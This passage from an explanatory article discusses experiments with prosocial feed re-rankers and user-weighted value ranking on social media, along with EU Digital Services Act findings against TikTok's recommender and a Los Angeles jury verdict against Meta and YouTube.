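Diverse Approval was closest to the four-post example. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and the system favoured posts whose lower rating was higher. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against the views of real Republicans and Democrats.

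Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic scored the writing itself, using

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" refers to rhetoric such as moral outrage and scapegoating. Suppose that a thoughtful but angry post scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.5 for toxicity, and a calmer one scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The angry post ranks first on bridging alone. With the deductions it scores 0.15 and the calmer post scores 0.45, so their order reverses.

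The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the American presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, much as Piccardi and colleagues' extension had done on X. The final sample contained 9,386 adults who kept the extension for at least a week, about 62 per cent of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 of the 9,386 to keep the platforms' usual ranking and between 1,312 and 1,444 to each of the re-rankers.

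YouTube was not among the platforms. The re-rankers worked from text and did not move videos without captions, so a version for YouTube would have to rely on titles, descriptions or transcripts. The extension worked only on computers, so people who also used these platforms on their phones still saw the usual feeds there.

The surveys measured shorter exposure to the changes than the six months the researchers describe. Participants answered questions when they joined, just before the November election, and in mid-January. By then, the two re-rankers based on Jigsaw's classifiers had been running for about four months. The other three had been running for a little over three months on X and Reddit, and for less than three on Facebook.

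### Small effects on polarisation, time and experience

The table shows changes relative to the usual ranking. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Re-ranker | Affective polarisation | Reported experiences | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
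| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to −0.003. The measure combined people's feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they were having friends in each. On the 100-point scale used for feelings, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-run rise in polarisation in the United States.

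The 1.5-point fall was not statistically significant by itself, and the overall result is only moderately strong. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the re-rankers had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. But the researchers had registered this measure in advance, all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size. The re-rankers probably reduced polarisation slightly.

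The data can't show which re-ranker worked best. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, but its interval, about −0.05 to +0.02, includes the estimate for Add News. The results suggest that adding good material can work without removing anything, and that demoting outrage may help when a platform only reorders posts.

Well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. The result for knowledge is surprising because Add News put more reliable reporting into people's feeds. People became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

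People reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something "bad for the world". The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes re-rankers accounted for most of the decline. News is often upsetting, and posts that contradict a person's beliefs can be unpleasant to read. Both also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

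This is a real example of the trade-off in the formula with λ, the weight on harm to others. Readers of the feed with added news reported slightly worse experiences, but they also felt a little less hostile towards the other party, which may benefit people who never saw that feed. A platform that judged the change only by user surveys would probably have rejected it.

The effects on time were larger in proportion. In the monitored browsers, participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the combined figures amount to a fall of about 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit, and a rise of 11 per cent on X.

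These combined figures need some caution because they are almost identical to those the researchers give for the two Jigsaw re-rankers alone. A simple average of all five effects on X is about 0.13 minutes a day, well below 0.32. The combined results for time therefore seem to describe those two re-rankers rather than the whole set, probably because the others started later and the statistical method compared people by starting date.

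Even so, two of the re-rankers clearly increased time on X by rearranging or replacing posts, which means X's own ranking was not the best possible at holding people's attention. X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which may produce more replies and likes but less viewing time. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X by 17 per cent. A less divisive feed can therefore reduce or increase engagement, depending on the platform and the method.

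The researchers expect that polarisation would fall more than it did in their experiment if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt and the new feed would also reach phones. This is plausible but untested. Few outside teams could run a larger experiment, since recruitment for this one cost more than $400,000 and involved contacting over 250,000 people. A platform could run one on its existing users without recruiting anyone.

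### Letting users set the weights

Every re-ranker in the challenge reflected its designers' idea of a better feed. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let users decide instead. Their system uses the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' study, which come from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the system ranks posts by

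score = Σ weight × strength of the value in the post

Suppose a user weights caring at 1, achievement at 0.5 and wealth at −1. A post about a neighbour's charity run, with caring at 5 and achievement at 2, scores 5 + 1 = 6. A post about a promotion and a new sports car, with achievement at 4 and wealth at 5, scores 2 − 5 = −3. A joke that expresses none of the three values scores 0 and appears between them.

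The model's ratings seem accurate enough for this purpose. On a set of 4,562 posts, they differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual human rater's ratings differed from the other raters' average by 1.07. But the average human rating may be biased, and the researchers warn that language models tend to reflect Western values.

In the first of two experiments, 141 American X users each compared two feeds built from posts in their own "For You" feed, one ranked by a value important to them and the other in X's usual order. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76 per cent of comparisons, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 90 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked by "respect", meaning avoiding upsetting others.

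In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised the resulting feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed several. Further changes made little difference to this figure. People can therefore control a feed this way, but when they change several weights they often can't tell whether the system has done what they asked.

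Participants who could adjust all 19 values tended to choose weights in line with their answers to a questionnaire about personal values, with an average correlation of 0.39. Posts about the welfare of others increased most in their feeds, while posts about personal success increased much less. X's own ranking had favoured pleasure and novelty.

These experiments tested whether people could recognise their choices in the new feeds. Each participant used the system in a single session, and the researchers did not measure political attitudes, well-being or how long people would keep using it. The system also worked only with posts that X had already selected, so it could not show posts expressing a particular value if X had selected none.

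The list of values lets users bring the environment into the ranking, and viewers could recognise at least nine of the ten feeds ranked by connection to nature. But the model rates the values a post expresses, not the consequences of showing it. A video celebrating an unspoilt island would score highly for connection to nature even if it persuaded thousands of viewers to fly there.

### Who should choose the values

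When companies choose which problems to fix, their designers' moral views have a large influence. Stray and colleagues describe an alternative used by a volunteer service that delivered donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their priorities. Deliveries were then put to a vote in which each model ranked the options, with more points for higher places. Deliveries became fairer, and participants also considered the new system fairer. The method worked for a small service whose members shared a purpose, but it would be much harder to apply to billions of users who disagree about politics.

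Letting each user choose avoids imposing one set of values on everybody, but it does not address harm to other people. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party could ask for more of them and be satisfied, while the people that user then treats worse would have no say. User control can therefore close much of the gap between what people click on and what they want, but the system may still give no weight to harm to others.

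Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a compromise in which users could adjust a value only within limits set by how the wider population feels about it, so that nobody could remove opposing values completely. They also suggest adding bridging posts to each person's feed. Both measures would limit users' freedom in order to protect something that other people value. Somebody would still have to decide where the limits should be, and a government or company could use the same controls to promote its own values.

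A classifier can also fail to measure the value it was designed to reward. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had planned to reward "nuance" but dropped it because the classifier's scores mostly depended on the length of a comment. Creators who could see what such a ranking rewarded might have learned to write longer comments rather than more thoughtful ones. The organisers also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which too often flagged constructive posts.

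Companies also have to be willing to adopt the change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that platforms often decide which changes to launch based on engagement. A company that judged the challenge's results this way would accept some re-rankers on X and reject Diverse Approval, without considering their effects on hostility. Regulation is one way to make companies consider effects other than engagement.

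### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on the responsibilities of online services, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The Act does not specify what a recommender should maximise.

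Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks that their services, including the design of their recommenders, create for society. These risks include harm to public debate, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The Act therefore requires platforms to consider some effects that engagement metrics don't measure, but its list of risks does not name environmental damage.

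The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened an investigation of TikTok in 2024 and has announced three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, in February, concerned compulsive use. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) identifies the features in question as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission thought that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night, and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

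The Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by switching off infinite scrolling after a time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless", and said it would challenge them. The second set of findings, in July, concerned the protection of children's accounts.

The third set, announced on 6 November, dealt directly with recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises concerns about rabbit holes of videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. TikTok recommends more of these videos as a person interacts with them, which the Commission believes can damage the mental health of children and vulnerable adults.

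*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day may be harmful, even if a single one is harmless. Removing individual videos would not solve this problem, because the harm comes from the sequence.

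TikTok already uses what it calls "dispersion" to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers this ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch.

This would change the objective itself and follows the same reasoning as YouTube's viewer surveys. It should help people who keep watching videos they would rather avoid. It would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for more diet videos, so TikTok would still need to limit repetition on some subjects, even when users ask for more.

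TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Outsiders can't yet judge the dispute properly because the Commission is keeping its specific tests secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

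TikTok's published risk assessment gives some support to the Commission's criticism. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated the remaining risk from these kinds of use as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those figures don't measure dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also doesn't say in the assessment how many similar videos in a row it considers acceptable.

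TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin cites Bloomberg reporting that the company kept about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In August 2026 American senators demanded answers about the death of a 16-year-old boy in that group. Comparing the group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether they reduced harm.

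The findings are not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The KIDS Act, an EU law that the Commission proposed in September 2026, would go further by banning platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials said that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

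### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

A US court case has also tested whether companies are responsible for the design of their platforms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

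YouTube argued that it is a video service, not a social media platform. Both companies questioned whether the case conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features the companies had designed, such as autoplay, which the lawyers said encouraged longer and less deliberate use.

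Design is harder to separate from content in a recommender than in autoplay. A company designs its ranking, but the ranking affects people through the videos it selects, most of which other people made. Section 230 would protect all ranking if the courts treated it as part of those videos, but companies could face claims over how they choose what to recommend if the courts treated ranking as a product like any other.

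This case and the findings against TikTok concerned compulsive use and mental health, not political polarisation. The person harmed in such cases is usually the user, and a court can examine her history and decide whether a company's negligence contributed to her illness. It would be much harder to trace a country's political hostility, or the carbon emissions from extra consumption, to one company's ranking.

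The verdict is also weak evidence about the average user. The jury decided what had happened to one person, and a design could seriously harm a few people while having little effect on most.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies' requests for a new trial in early June 2026. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July and will submit their detailed arguments later. The result could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.
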